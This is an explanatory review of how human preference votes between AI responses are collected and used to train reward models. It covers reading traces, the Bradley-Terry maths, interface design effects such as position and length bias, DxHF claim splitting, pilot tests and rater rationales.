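# Collecting human preferences between AI responses while recording how raters read

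## Preference annotation and what a bare vote leaves out

Preference annotation means asking people to compare responses from an AI system and recording which one they prefer. A rater reads a prompt and two responses to it (sometimes more), then picks one. The response they pick is called "chosen" and the one they pass over is called "rejected". Companies and researchers collect thousands of these choices to train chatbots, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which answer is better when they see both.

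The method is one of several training stages that follow a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Where a program can check answers, as in much of mathematics, developers now also train models using the results of those checks. Some preference votes come from language models instead of people. In the book's chapter on preference data, Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI votes used to train the latest models is unknown.

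### One item and one vote

In one example from PreferRead, a dataset that de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) present in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, the task is to decide which of two responses is more helpful. The prompt reads: "What are some interesting flavorings i can mix with my beef patties?" One response suggests, in a single sentence, something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentions mayonnaise, mustard and other condiments, then says that "the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is it's used as a weapon", promises further uses of mayonnaise and offers more recipes.

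The rater chose the mayonnaise response.

Most datasets would record nothing more about this vote. Someone looking at it later couldn't tell whether the rater misread the text, clicked on the wrong side, or simply wanted the longer answer. PreferRead's interface blurs the text and logs where each rater's cursor uncovers it. This rater's cursor lingered on the line about the weapon, so the rater very probably saw the strangest claim on the screen and preferred the response anyway, though the reason is still unknown.

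The prompt and both responses come from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. (HH stands for "helpful and harmless".) Many later studies take their test items from it, including all 1,000 items in PreferRead. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team collected the data. Raters chatted with a language model about any task that text can handle. At each turn they picked one of two possible responses, and the conversation went on from there. For the helpful part, they picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The team gathered about 118,000 comparisons for the helpful part and 44,000 for the harmless part, with one vote on each.

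The dataset is old by the standards of the field, and it includes content that a current chatbot would be unlikely to produce, such as a mention of weaponised mayonnaise. Researchers still use it, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark for alignment research. Findings about how people read these items may not carry over to comparisons between newer models, whose responses have fewer glaring faults.

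### From the vote to a trained model

After a rater votes, the dataset keeps the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. A reward model learns from many such triples. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single numerical score at the end of a response. Training adjusts the model until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

What connects scores to votes is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

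P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

Suppose a partly trained reward model gives the mayonnaise response (A) a score of 1 and the teriyaki response (B) a score of 2. The difference is −1, so the formula gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, but the rater picks A. Training measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual vote. That error is 1.31 here, and would have been 0.31 if the rater had picked B. Training then adjusts the two scores in proportion to one minus the same probability, which is 0.73 for the vote for A and would have been 0.27 for a vote for B. The unexpected vote therefore changes the scores about 2.7 times as much as the expected one would have.

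Votes that contradict the reward model's prediction have a larger effect on training. This helps when the vote reflects a judgement the model has yet to learn, but it also amplifies the mistake when a tired rater clicked at random. The prompt, chosen response and rejected response are identical in both cases, so they can't show which one occurred.

Two methods then use the votes to train the chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses no separate reward model and directly raises the language model's probability of each chosen response relative to the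 rejected one.

The arithmetic above also applies to DPO, which keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the score with a multiple of log(π/π_ref). Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave it. A careless vote is likely to produce a pair that the current model ranks contrary to the vote, and the update gives most weight to such pairs, as Rafailov and colleagues point out.

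The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that each response has one underlying strength, which votes reflect with some noise. Lambert calls this a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". Because the formula gives only one number, a probability of 0.73 could describe either a single rater who wavers and would pick A about three times in four, or a population in which about three in four people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

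Developers could train reward models on more than the bare choice, and some have. Bai and colleagues let raters mark how strongly they preferred a response, then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. For Llama 2, Meta trained the reward model to separate the two scores by a wider margin when the stated preference was stronger, but Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team removed the margin after its benefits shrank. This history is relevant to proposals to record how raters read, because raters were already reporting preference strength with one extra click, and developers still commonly reduce those reports to chosen and rejected.

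### What goes missing

A vote for A looks the same whether the rater finished both responses or gave up on B after a line. de Langis and colleagues found that raters often decide before they have finished reading, and that the words they skip cluster towards the ends of responses, especially rejected ones. Stopping early can be sensible, as when a response misunderstands the question in its first sentence, but raters can miss a decisive flaw that appears later or takes work to find. Bai and colleagues did not expect their raters to check many facts, and observed that the raters often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. A reward model scores the entire response, so the closing paragraphs get credit for a win even if the rater never looked at them.

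A vote also does not show whether the choice was easy. Lambert reproduces two ChatGPT responses so similar in content that a choice between them means little, yet a vote on such a pair would normally carry the same weight in training as a vote against plain nonsense. Asking raters how hard the decision was would help somewhat. But Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, argue that what people report after reading may not reflect their mental processes while reading, so they recorded raters' eye movements. They take this premise from earlier psychology, and it does not show that raters' self-reports in particular are poor.

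The third gap is that a bare vote doesn't show why two raters disagreed. They may want different things from a chatbot, or one of them may have been careless. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several votes on each item, where raters diverged on more than 30% of examples. They read disputed items by hand and sorted the causes into ten categories. Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. For instance, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one response ran to 356 words and the other to 53, and it is hard to call a vote for either one an error.

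Reward models handle disputed pairs badly. Zhang and colleagues trained several and found that the gap between the two responses' scores was about as large when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual vote instead of only the majority's choice. A chatbot trained on those scores learns one group's preferences as though everyone shared them.

This is good evidence that much disagreement is real, but weaker evidence about any particular vote, because the researchers assigned the causes afterwards from the disputed examples. A rater who picks the 53-word answer about necklaces may like brevity, or may not have finished reading the other 303 words. The taxonomy also has a category for factual mistakes and broken output, which covered 14% of the disputed items from one dataset and 24% from the other. In those items, one rater may have caught an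 error that another missed.

How to handle a disagreement between two raters depends on its cause. If they hold different views, both votes belong in the data. If one of them hardly read the responses, that rater's vote should be removed. If both found the decision close, a third and fourth vote would be more useful than either of the first two. de Langis and colleagues propose using reading records to tell these cases apart, which assumes that reading leaves traces researchers can interpret.

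### What reading looks like from outside

As people read, their eyes stop for about a quarter of a second, jump seven to nine letters, and stop again. The stops are called fixations, and readers take in the text during them. The jumps are called saccades. Some 10–15% of the movements are regressions, which go back to earlier text. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, a review of eye-movement research, also reports that readers of English fixate only about 70% of the words. Persian readers skip words too. In *The PSR corpus*, a collection of their eye movements, they skipped 23% of words on the first pass, mostly short, frequent and predictable ones. A rater can skip a word like "the" without missing anything, so a sound measure of reading cannot require a fixation on every word.

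Regressions are small eye movements, often within a line or even a word. Raters also make a much larger movement, usually called re-reading, when they return to a whole response after leaving it for the other one. A mouse cursor can register re-reading as well as an eye tracker can.

The time a rater spends on a word is informative because it depends largely on how hard the word is to process. Readers look longer at rare or unexpected words. *Guiding the Gaze*, a study of how typography affects reading, notes that fixations generally become longer and more numerous when a reader has difficulty. However, *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, a meta-analysis, cites estimates that people's minds wander 20–40% of the time while reading, and in theory the difficulty of the words should then have less influence on where the eyes rest. A long pause can mean that a word was hard,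 that a claim was startling, or that the rater was thinking about something else. A rater who lingers over a phrase may be amused, baffled or impressed by it.

Norms from ordinary reading are a loose guide to what careful rating should look like, because most large collections of eye movements come from people reading a text for the first time with no particular goal, and a rater has one. *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025) recorded 360 readers of English news articles and showed half of them a question before each paragraph, because reading without a specific goal is only a fraction of everyday reading. A rater looking for a reason to prefer one response probably reads more like the people who knew the question in advance.

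### The price of knowing more

Collecting votes is expensive even without recording how raters read. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Logging the seconds between the display of an item and the vote adds almost nothing to that cost. Blurring the text so that raters have to uncover it with the cursor slows them down, and they should be paid for the extra time. Laboratory eye trackers give the finest detail, but they need special hardware and raters who come in person.

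Records of how raters read can also be used in very different ways. A project that only wants to throw out careless votes might manage with a timer, while one that wants to understand disagreements needs to know who read what, and in which order. The most ambitious use is to learn preferences from behaviour, known as implicit feedback. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) pursue this in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* because, by one estimate they cite, only 1–3% of chatbot users ever click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas nearly everyone at a computer moves a mouse. Anyone planning a collection has to decide which records of reading are worth keeping, and for which of these uses.

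## Arranging the comparison on the screen

Screen layout and answer buttons can change how raters vote. Survey researchers have known for decades that the wording and order of questions affect the answers, and in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues found the same effect in training data. They asked 917 people to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and randomly assigned each person to one of five screen designs. One design put the hate speech and offensive language questions on a single screen, while the other four separated them and varied which came first.

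Raters marked between 26.8% and 33.5% of tweets as hate speech, and between 51.6% and 59.0% as offensive, depending on the design. The single screen produced the lowest share of both. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. They then trained separate models on the labels from each design, and the models classified some new tweets differently. Two models trained on labels from one design would not match perfectly either, so the design explains only part of the difference.

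### Together or one at a time

Most preference tools show two responses side by side under the prompt, so raters can look back and forth instead of relying on memory. The alternative is to show each response alone, ask for a score, and work out the preference from the scores. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, but that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. Numerical scores have the same problem. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image aesthetics, one rater averaged 2.30 out of 5 and another averaged 3.65. The raters agreed more closely when they compared images in pairs.

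The two layouts often lead to different preferences. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for single responses and, separately, direct comparisons of the same responses. On 500 pairs, the two methods gave different results nearly 60% of the time. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. In 14%, they produced opposite winners, which is about a third of the pairs for which both methods produced a winner. Ordinary disagreement between people explains some of these differences. When four people compared the same pairs, one person's choice matched the majority of the other three only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side said "equal".

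Bansal and colleagues also found that a reward model can look better when the test uses the same format as its training data. They trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the chosen responses by comparing them, those picked by the comparison-trained model improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points, and those picked by the score-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the two were about level. A builder who tests a model with the same kind of question that produced its training data may therefore overestimate the improvement.

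Showing responses one at a time makes reading easier to record, because a timer can measure how long each response is on the screen. A side-by-side layout requires cursor or gaze positions to divide the time between the responses.

Some projects have raters score each response before comparing the pair. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), the scores covered points such as factual grounding and safety. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also collected scores before comparisons for Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparison captured differences that a five-point score was too coarse to show.

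### Two responses or several

Raters can also rank more than two responses at once. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked all the responses to a prompt on one page. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and the rater reads four texts instead of the twelve needed for six separate comparisons. The six pairs are not independent, though, because a rater who misreads one response can get up to three of them wrong.

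In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models at once in four panels, then ranked the models and scored each from 0 to 100. The highest-scored model was also ranked first in only 68.8% of trials, although the same person gave both answers about the same conversations. In the earlier PRISM study, which supplied the participants, the researchers told the models to keep responses under 50 words, partly to reduce fatigue. Few projects can shorten their responses that much, and a reading path through four long texts is hard to interpret, so two responses are safer for a project that studies reading.

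### A forced choice, a tie or a scale

Wang and colleagues gave raters six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", none of them neutral. They wanted to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look more closely at small differences. *DesignPref* (2025), which collected designers' preferences between screen designs, used a four-point scale without a neutral option for much the same reason.

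When raters must choose between two close responses, they may choose differently. Wang and colleagues sent most items to three to five raters and averaged the results. After rounding, 22% of items came out at zero because raters had picked opposite sides, and the team left those items out of training. With only one rater per item, each of them would have been recorded as an ordinary win for one response, and the winner would have depended on who rated it.

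On some items, raters may have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses the survey-research term "non-attitude" for an answer that people give because they were asked and may not repeat later. According to the paper, many votes probably do reflect stable preferences, especially where one response is clearly better, but non-attitudes are likely to be more common on ambiguous or value-laden items.

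Ties may help show how closely matched two models are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the median tie rate for a pair of models was 11.4%, but 21.1% for closely matched pairs. Yet datasets of human preferences rarely include an option for indifference, because a tie seems uninformative, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). Dropping ties also tends to make differences look larger. If model A wins 48 votes, model B wins 32 and 20 are ties, A has 60% of the votes without the ties, but 58% if each tie counts as half a vote for each model.

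A tie button also lets raters avoid a hard choice. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some raters never declared a tie, while one declared ties on 25.7% of pairs. Raters who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. They may have missed real differences or been more honest about close calls. Reading records could help distinguish these cases, since a tie declared after reading both responses in full is more credible than one declared after three seconds.

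A graded scale adds information without requiring extra clicks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side again for 73.9% of their "much better" votes but only 58.6% of their "slightly better" votes. The sample is small, but the gap is consistent with weak preferences being less stable.

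Ratings of preference strength can also improve training. Wang and colleagues multiplied the reward model's error by one, two or three according to how strongly the rater preferred a response. This raised the model's score from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response. Requiring a wider margin for stronger preferences, as Meta did for Llama 2, gave no improvement in the same comparison. For a study of reading, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle looks like the best default, because close pairs are among the most interesting and a forced choice hides them.

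### One question or several

A rater asked which response is better must weigh accuracy, tone, length and other qualities together, and raters will weigh them differently. Asking separate questions reveals some of those differences. Participants in PRISM-X chose the response they preferred and, separately, the one that felt most personalised. The two choices differed in about a fifth of trials. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), raters judged which of two answers seemed more human and which they preferred, so the researchers could count the items on which the majority choice differed between the two questions.

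When raters answer several questions, the order of the questions can affect their answers. Kern and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, but 39.3% when asked about offensive language first. In a preference task, listing criteria before the overall question may remind raters of things they would otherwise have ignored. If the overall question comes first, they may fill in the criteria to justify the choice they have already made.

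The instructions can also rank the criteria. Raters in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) judged correctness first, and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. Such a rule should make votes more uniform, but partly by replacing the raters' priorities with the builder's.

The wording of the question can affect which option people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied comparisons between short drives by a vehicle that wins and loses points. A person could reasonably judge the drives by which earned more points, or by which had the better decisions given where it started. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the intended rule in some settings but not in others. Training people to follow a rule had a stronger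 effect, but in a follow-up they failed to apply one of the rules in a new setting, perhaps because the training had tired them. The study did not include chatbot responses, for which the competing rules are harder to define.

### Position, model names and other cues

People slightly favour responses in some positions on the screen. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order of their four panels, so each position would have won 25% of the time if position had no effect. The rightmost won 28.6%, and the others won between 23.2% and 24.1%. With two equally good responses, an advantage of that size would give one side about 54% of the votes. The language model that simulated the participants was far more biased. After holding its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last model best in 7.2%, so randomising the order matters even more when AI raters supply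 some of the votes.

HelpSteer2-Preference shows that a position effect is hard to distinguish from a difference in quality without a reliable record of the order. Raters preferred Response 2 on 41.6% of items and Response 1 on 36.5%. This may be a position effect, but Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have produced more of the second responses, and the helpfulness scores had a similar gap. Randomly assigning the responses to positions would have ruled out the explanation based on stronger models. Random assignment does not remove position bias from individual votes, so the tool should also save which response appeared on which side.

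The items also need to be shuffled separately for each rater. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* that the previous item can shift the next label or score in either direction. If every rater sees the items in the same order, their labels and scores are all distorted in the same way.

Model names are easier to deal with because the builder can hide them. Kirk and colleagues used labels such as "Model A" and reassigned them for each topic, so participants could not come to favor one label. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* also hid the training methods and automatic scores, and *Too Good to Be Real?* hid vote counts, dates and authors' names. Any of these details would give raters a reason to choose before reading the responses.

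### Length, formatting and scrolling

In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in a first response was associated with 1.57 times the odds of winning. Responses averaged roughly 300 characters, so 100 characters is about a third of the average length. Kirk and colleagues did not assign length at random, and longer responses may also have been more useful. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between chosen and rejected responses, but they had limited all responses to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. A builder can match the lengths within each pair, which makes the sample less realistic, or keep the natural lengths and account for them in the analysis.

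Chang and colleagues randomly instructed their models to answer in bullet points, which let them check whether the structure of a response affected where people looked. Without random assignment, bullet points would probably be more common in some models' responses and on some topics, making the effect of formatting hard to separate from those of model and topic.

To fit long responses on the screen, both Chang and colleagues and *Too Good to Be Real?* used boxes of limited height that scroll separately. This keeps the two responses next to each other, but a rater can vote without seeing the end of either. Since raters tend to skip the endings, the tool should at least log how far the rater scrolls each box. Cursor-revealed text, where words stay blurred until the cursor reaches them, will probably make long responses even more tiring to read.

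For general usability, AI Evals FAQ's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends displaying outputs as their users would see them, collapsing minor details, showing progress, offering keyboard shortcuts and keeping everything else to a minimum. In a reading study, the log should include clicks that expand collapsed details, because raters can't read those details until they click.

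### Letting raters skip

Wang and colleagues let raters skip items beyond their knowledge and mark "neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that choosing between them was pointless. These options left fewer than 10% of items with fewer than three usable votes, which is a small loss in return for avoiding guesses.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* used a single button for "both bad" and "cannot judge". Separate buttons would be better, because "both bad" is a judgement about the responses that developers could use, whereas "cannot judge" may only mean that the item went to the wrong person. Kern and colleagues note that survey respondents sometimes give false answers to shorten a questionnaire. A skip button will likewise attract some raters who just want to finish. Comparing how often different raters skip the same items should reveal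 them.

### Splitting responses into claims

All of these choices leave the responses as two blocks of text. Shi and colleagues built DxHF to change that. They argue that raters struggle with long responses because they must read both, remember them and work out which parts correspond.

The DxHF interface uses GPT-4 to split each sentence of the two responses into claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, a sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing and another about directing. A second model scores each claim's relevance to the conversation from 0 to 1, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. It also draws lines between similar claims in the two responses and labels each line with a keyword. Pointing at a claim highlights the linked claims and the original wording. The full responses remain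 on either side of the claims, which raters can show or hide with a button.

The team first tested the idea on simulated raters, using 50 pairs from HH-RLHF. A language model scored the helpfulness of either the full response or its separate claims, and the simulated rater chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in scores multiplied by a factor β. The higher β is, the more consistently the rater picks the response with the higher score, and at β = 0 the choice is random. Combining splitting, ranking and linking gave the most accurate choices at every level of β, and below β = 2 every version with claims did better than the full text.

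This result is weaker than it looks because Shi and colleagues describe the score for a split response as an average, but their formula adds up the claims' scores. Suppose a model scores two full responses 0.7 and 0.6. At β = 1, the simulated rater picks the better one 52% of the time. If each response instead has ten claims with those same average scores, the sums are 7 and 6, and the rater picks the better one 73% of the time. Adding the scores widens the gap between the responses, which makes the choice less random without improving the rater's understanding. This effect would help most at low values of β.

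The study with real people is more informative. Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers, who each completed five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display, in counterbalanced order. Their choices matched the HH-RLHF label 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.03). DxHF took 18 seconds longer on average. When the team excluded people who rated their certainty 5 out of 5, the gain among the remaining 138 participants rose to 6.4 points. These 138 are most of the original group, and because they rated their certainty after using each interface, the interface may have affected who counted as uncertain.

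"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with the HH-RLHF label. Shi and colleagues describe the labels as the most popular votes, but Bai and colleagues collected only one vote per comparison, so each label is one person's choice. A rater who notices a flaw that the original rater missed would count as wrong. Results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that the labels are noisy. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on HH-RLHF scored no higher than 60% on RewardBench's hard chat questions, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%.

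A bigger concern is that all the votes were on the same ten items. Each interface received 800 votes, so the gain of 4.7 points amounts to about 38 votes. If the votes were spread evenly, each item had about 80 per interface, and a shift of 24 points on just two items would produce the entire gain. Shi and colleagues also removed short responses, pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, and questions that needed specialist knowledge. So the results cover a narrow range of comparisons and exclude the specialist ones, where raters may need the most help.

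Fading text also directs attention, and a claim's relevance to the question is a poor guide to its importance for the vote. In the beef patty example from PreferRead, the claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon would probably get a low relevance score and appear in pale grey, though it is the most obvious fault in the response. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 raters in which people who saw labels suggested by a language model adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. Those people felt more confident but worked no faster. DxHF does not suggest an answer, so its influence should be weaker, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could introduce a bias. They also report that votes varied less with DxHF, which could mean that people understood the responses better or that the shading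 pushed them all the same way.

A smaller study with 36 people compared the full DxHF with versions that lacked either the links or the shading. Participants rated the full version the most useful, at 4.31 out of 5, against 3.94 without links and 3.81 without shading. The differences in accuracy are too small to show much. Each version received 108 votes, so the gap between 66.7% for the full version and 65.7% without links is a single vote. The version without shading had about four fewer correct votes than the full version.

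Shi and colleagues say that DxHF does not suit judgements of coherence, tone or style, which is a serious restriction because preference training is largely about style. One participant also warned that analysing claims could mislead people who never read the whole text. DxHF seems most useful for long factual responses, with the shading off until someone has tested how it affects votes.

### Testing the design before the main collection

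A builder can test most of these risks with a few dozen items. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, points out that repeating the same design shows whether the labels are stable, but not whether they depend on the design. Testing that requires changing the design while keeping the items fixed. The same is true of human raters, so a pilot needs at least two versions of the screen, with raters assigned to them at random. With 200 votes on each version, only differences of about ten percentage points or more will stand out clearly from chance, so a small pilot will catch only serious faults.

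| Choice | Main risk | Cheap pilot test |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Raters favour one side | Randomise the sides and count wins for each. A 54–46 split takes about 600 votes to detect |
| One at a time | Raters use the scores differently | Have people compare 30 of the same pairs directly and count opposite winners |
| Ranking several | Raters tire and skim | Ask for scores as well, and count how often the top score and top rank match |
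| Forced choice | Votes on close pairs are arbitrary | Repeat 30 items a few days later and count changed votes |
| Tie option | Raters use it to avoid work | Include pairs with one obviously broken response and count the ties |
| Graded scale | "Much better" means different things to different raters | Give everyone the same 20 items and compare how often each rater uses the ends of the scale |
| Separate criteria | Earlier questions influence later answers | Reverse the order of the questions for half the raters |
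| Hidden model names | Raters recognise a model by its style | Ask a few raters to guess which model wrote each response |
| Scrolling boxes | Raters vote without seeing the endings | Put a serious error in the last line of some responses and count how many raters catch it |
| Skip button | Raters skip anything difficult | Compare skip rates between raters on the same items |
| Split and faded claims | The shading steers the vote | Fade randomly chosen claims for half the raters and check whether the votes change |

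## Asking raters for their reasons

The reason a rater gives for a vote is called a rationale. Projects collect rationales in three main ways. Raters pick a reason from a menu, write a sentence or two, or mark passages in the responses and comment on them. Picking from a menu is quickest, while marking passages ties the reason most closely to the text.

### A menu

A menu costs one click. After each vote in PreferRead, de Langis and colleagues asked the rater to choose among "More Helpful", "More Accurate", "More Concise", "Less Harmful" and "Other". The answers are easy to count, and researchers can test whether raters who share a reason also tend to share a vote. (In PreferRead, the link fell just short of statistical significance.)

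Raters had to pick the more helpful response, so the option "More Helpful" only restates their vote. A rater who found one response friendlier or easier to follow has no matching option and will probably click "More Helpful" or "Other". The menu of reasons appears after the vote, but raters know its contents from the second item onwards, and this may steer them towards the listed qualities.

### A sentence or two

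Free text lets raters name qualities that the builder did not think of. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Nvidia's second large preference dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked raters to write 10 to 50 words about each choice, which takes 15 to 75 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. The dataset has 40,476 items with at least three raters each, so the raters wrote more than 120,000 reasons. They could search the internet but could not use language models, a ban that any project collecting free text now needs.

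Raters seem to give better explanations when they compare responses than when they score them. Bansal and colleagues found that people who compared two responses wrote longer explanations and focused on the differences. People who scored a correct response often wrote little more than that it followed the instruction. When the responses were short and simple, both groups wrote similar explanations.

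The reasons people write may still leave out some of what influenced them. For the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, Wang and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 24 possible influences each written reason mentioned. About 90% of the reasons mentioned factors close to the dataset's own criteria, such as helpfulness. Only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user's views, although earlier research had found that both substantially influence judgements. The team concluded that its guidelines had focused raters on substance. But the guidelines may instead have taught raters which reasons to write down. To find out, someone would have to check whether the same raters still favoured well-formatted or flattering responses when the substance was equal.

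### Marked passages

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked raters to mark what they liked and disliked in each response. Each response was a language model's answer to a difficult question, using a source document such as a restaurant review, a news story or a paper about AI. In a pilot, three raters explained their marks on 100 responses in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, including "It's too wordy" and "It misrepresents what the source actually says".

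Four new raters then followed a fixed order:

1. They read the question, thought about what they would want from an answer, and skimmed the source document.
2. They dragged the cursor over passages in both responses, which turned green for "like" or red for "dislike".
3. After each mark, a window opened with the list of reasons. They ticked as many as applied and could add their own.
4. They ticked reasons that applied to each response as a whole.
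5. They chose between the responses and wrote down why. The instructions reserved ties for exceptional cases.

On average, raters marked 0.5 liked and 4.7 disliked passages per response and ticked 3.8 reasons for each. The 1,448 marks were not very precise. They cover about 115,000 words, or roughly 80 words each, the length of a short paragraph.

All four raters worked on the same 100 items and agreed moderately on the vote, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (another chance-corrected measure, on which 1 is perfect agreement). They hardly agreed at all on the exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that raters who left a passage unmarked might still have accepted someone else's complaint about it. That is plausible, because nobody told raters to mark every fault, but the researchers did not ask them to review one another's marks.

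The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison. The extra 36 seconds amount to less than four seconds per mark, which is hardly enough to highlight a passage and tick several boxes, so marking probably replaced some of the thinking raters would otherwise have done silently. The percentage increase is also small because the plain comparison took seven minutes. For a chatbot exchange that takes one minute to judge, an extra 36 seconds would be a 60% increase.

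To turn the marks into training data, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the responses, revise them one disliked passage at a time, from the beginning of each response to the end. Each new version became the chosen response in a pair, with the previous version as the rejected one. A response with five disliked passages therefore produced five pairs, and the two texts in each pair differed mainly in the passage the rater disliked. The 277 responses produced 1,303 pairs.

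The researchers trained one copy of the model on these pairs and another on the raters' ordinary votes. Four people then compared the trained models' responses to 40 new prompts. On the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings, the model trained on revisions scored 1634 and the one trained on votes scored 1465. This gap means the model trained on revisions should win about 73% of the time. With only 40 prompts, the estimate is rough, and the 95% interval corresponds to win rates from 51% to 81%. The gap was even larger when an automatic judge based on GPT-4 compared responses to 138 prompts.

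CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that marking produces training pairs more than nine times as fast as voting. But the number of pairs mattered little. A sample of 277 revision pairs gave a rating of 1620, and pairing each original response with its final revision gave 1612. Neither result is clearly different from 1634.

Also, no version of the experiment had Llama revise its responses without human marks, so some of the gain may have come from revision itself rather than from the raters.

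A marked passage is good evidence that the rater saw it. But dragging a cursor across text adds dwell time unrelated to reading, and raters who are looking for faults to mark will read differently from raters who only have to choose a response. The tool should at least log marking separately from reading.

### Training on reasons

*Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) added a written reason to each preference pair and adapted DPO so that the model learned from the reason as well as the choice. Language models wrote all the reasons. In the main experiments, Mistral 7B Instruct explained why the chosen response was better, and the researchers then trained the same model on its own explanations.

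The reasons made training more efficient. On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed 9,000 pairs to reach a win rate of about 60% against the starting model, with GPT-4o as the judge. DPO with reasons reached that level with 3,000 pairs and later rose above 66%. Its responses were less than a fifth as long as those from ordinary DPO. The content of the reasons mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons so that none fitted its pair, their model won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the correct reasons. A model trained on reasons that stated the opposite of the truth won 10%.

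These results provide little evidence about the value of human reasons. Wang and colleagues note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that even the preferences in UltraFeedback, the other dataset in the study, came from GPT-4. A model that explains someone else's vote afterwards has no access to what caused it, yet its explanations improved training, so a reason can be useful for training without being the real cause of the vote.

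Raters' written reasons can also help train reward models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, took the written reasons from HelpSteer3, used GPT-5 to split them into separate points, and dropped the vague ones. They trained reward models that list their reasons before choosing a response. A model received a reward only if it made the right choice, and the reward was larger when its reasons matched the rater's more closely. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 82.9% on two tests of reward models, compared with 76.8% for the same model trained on choices alone.

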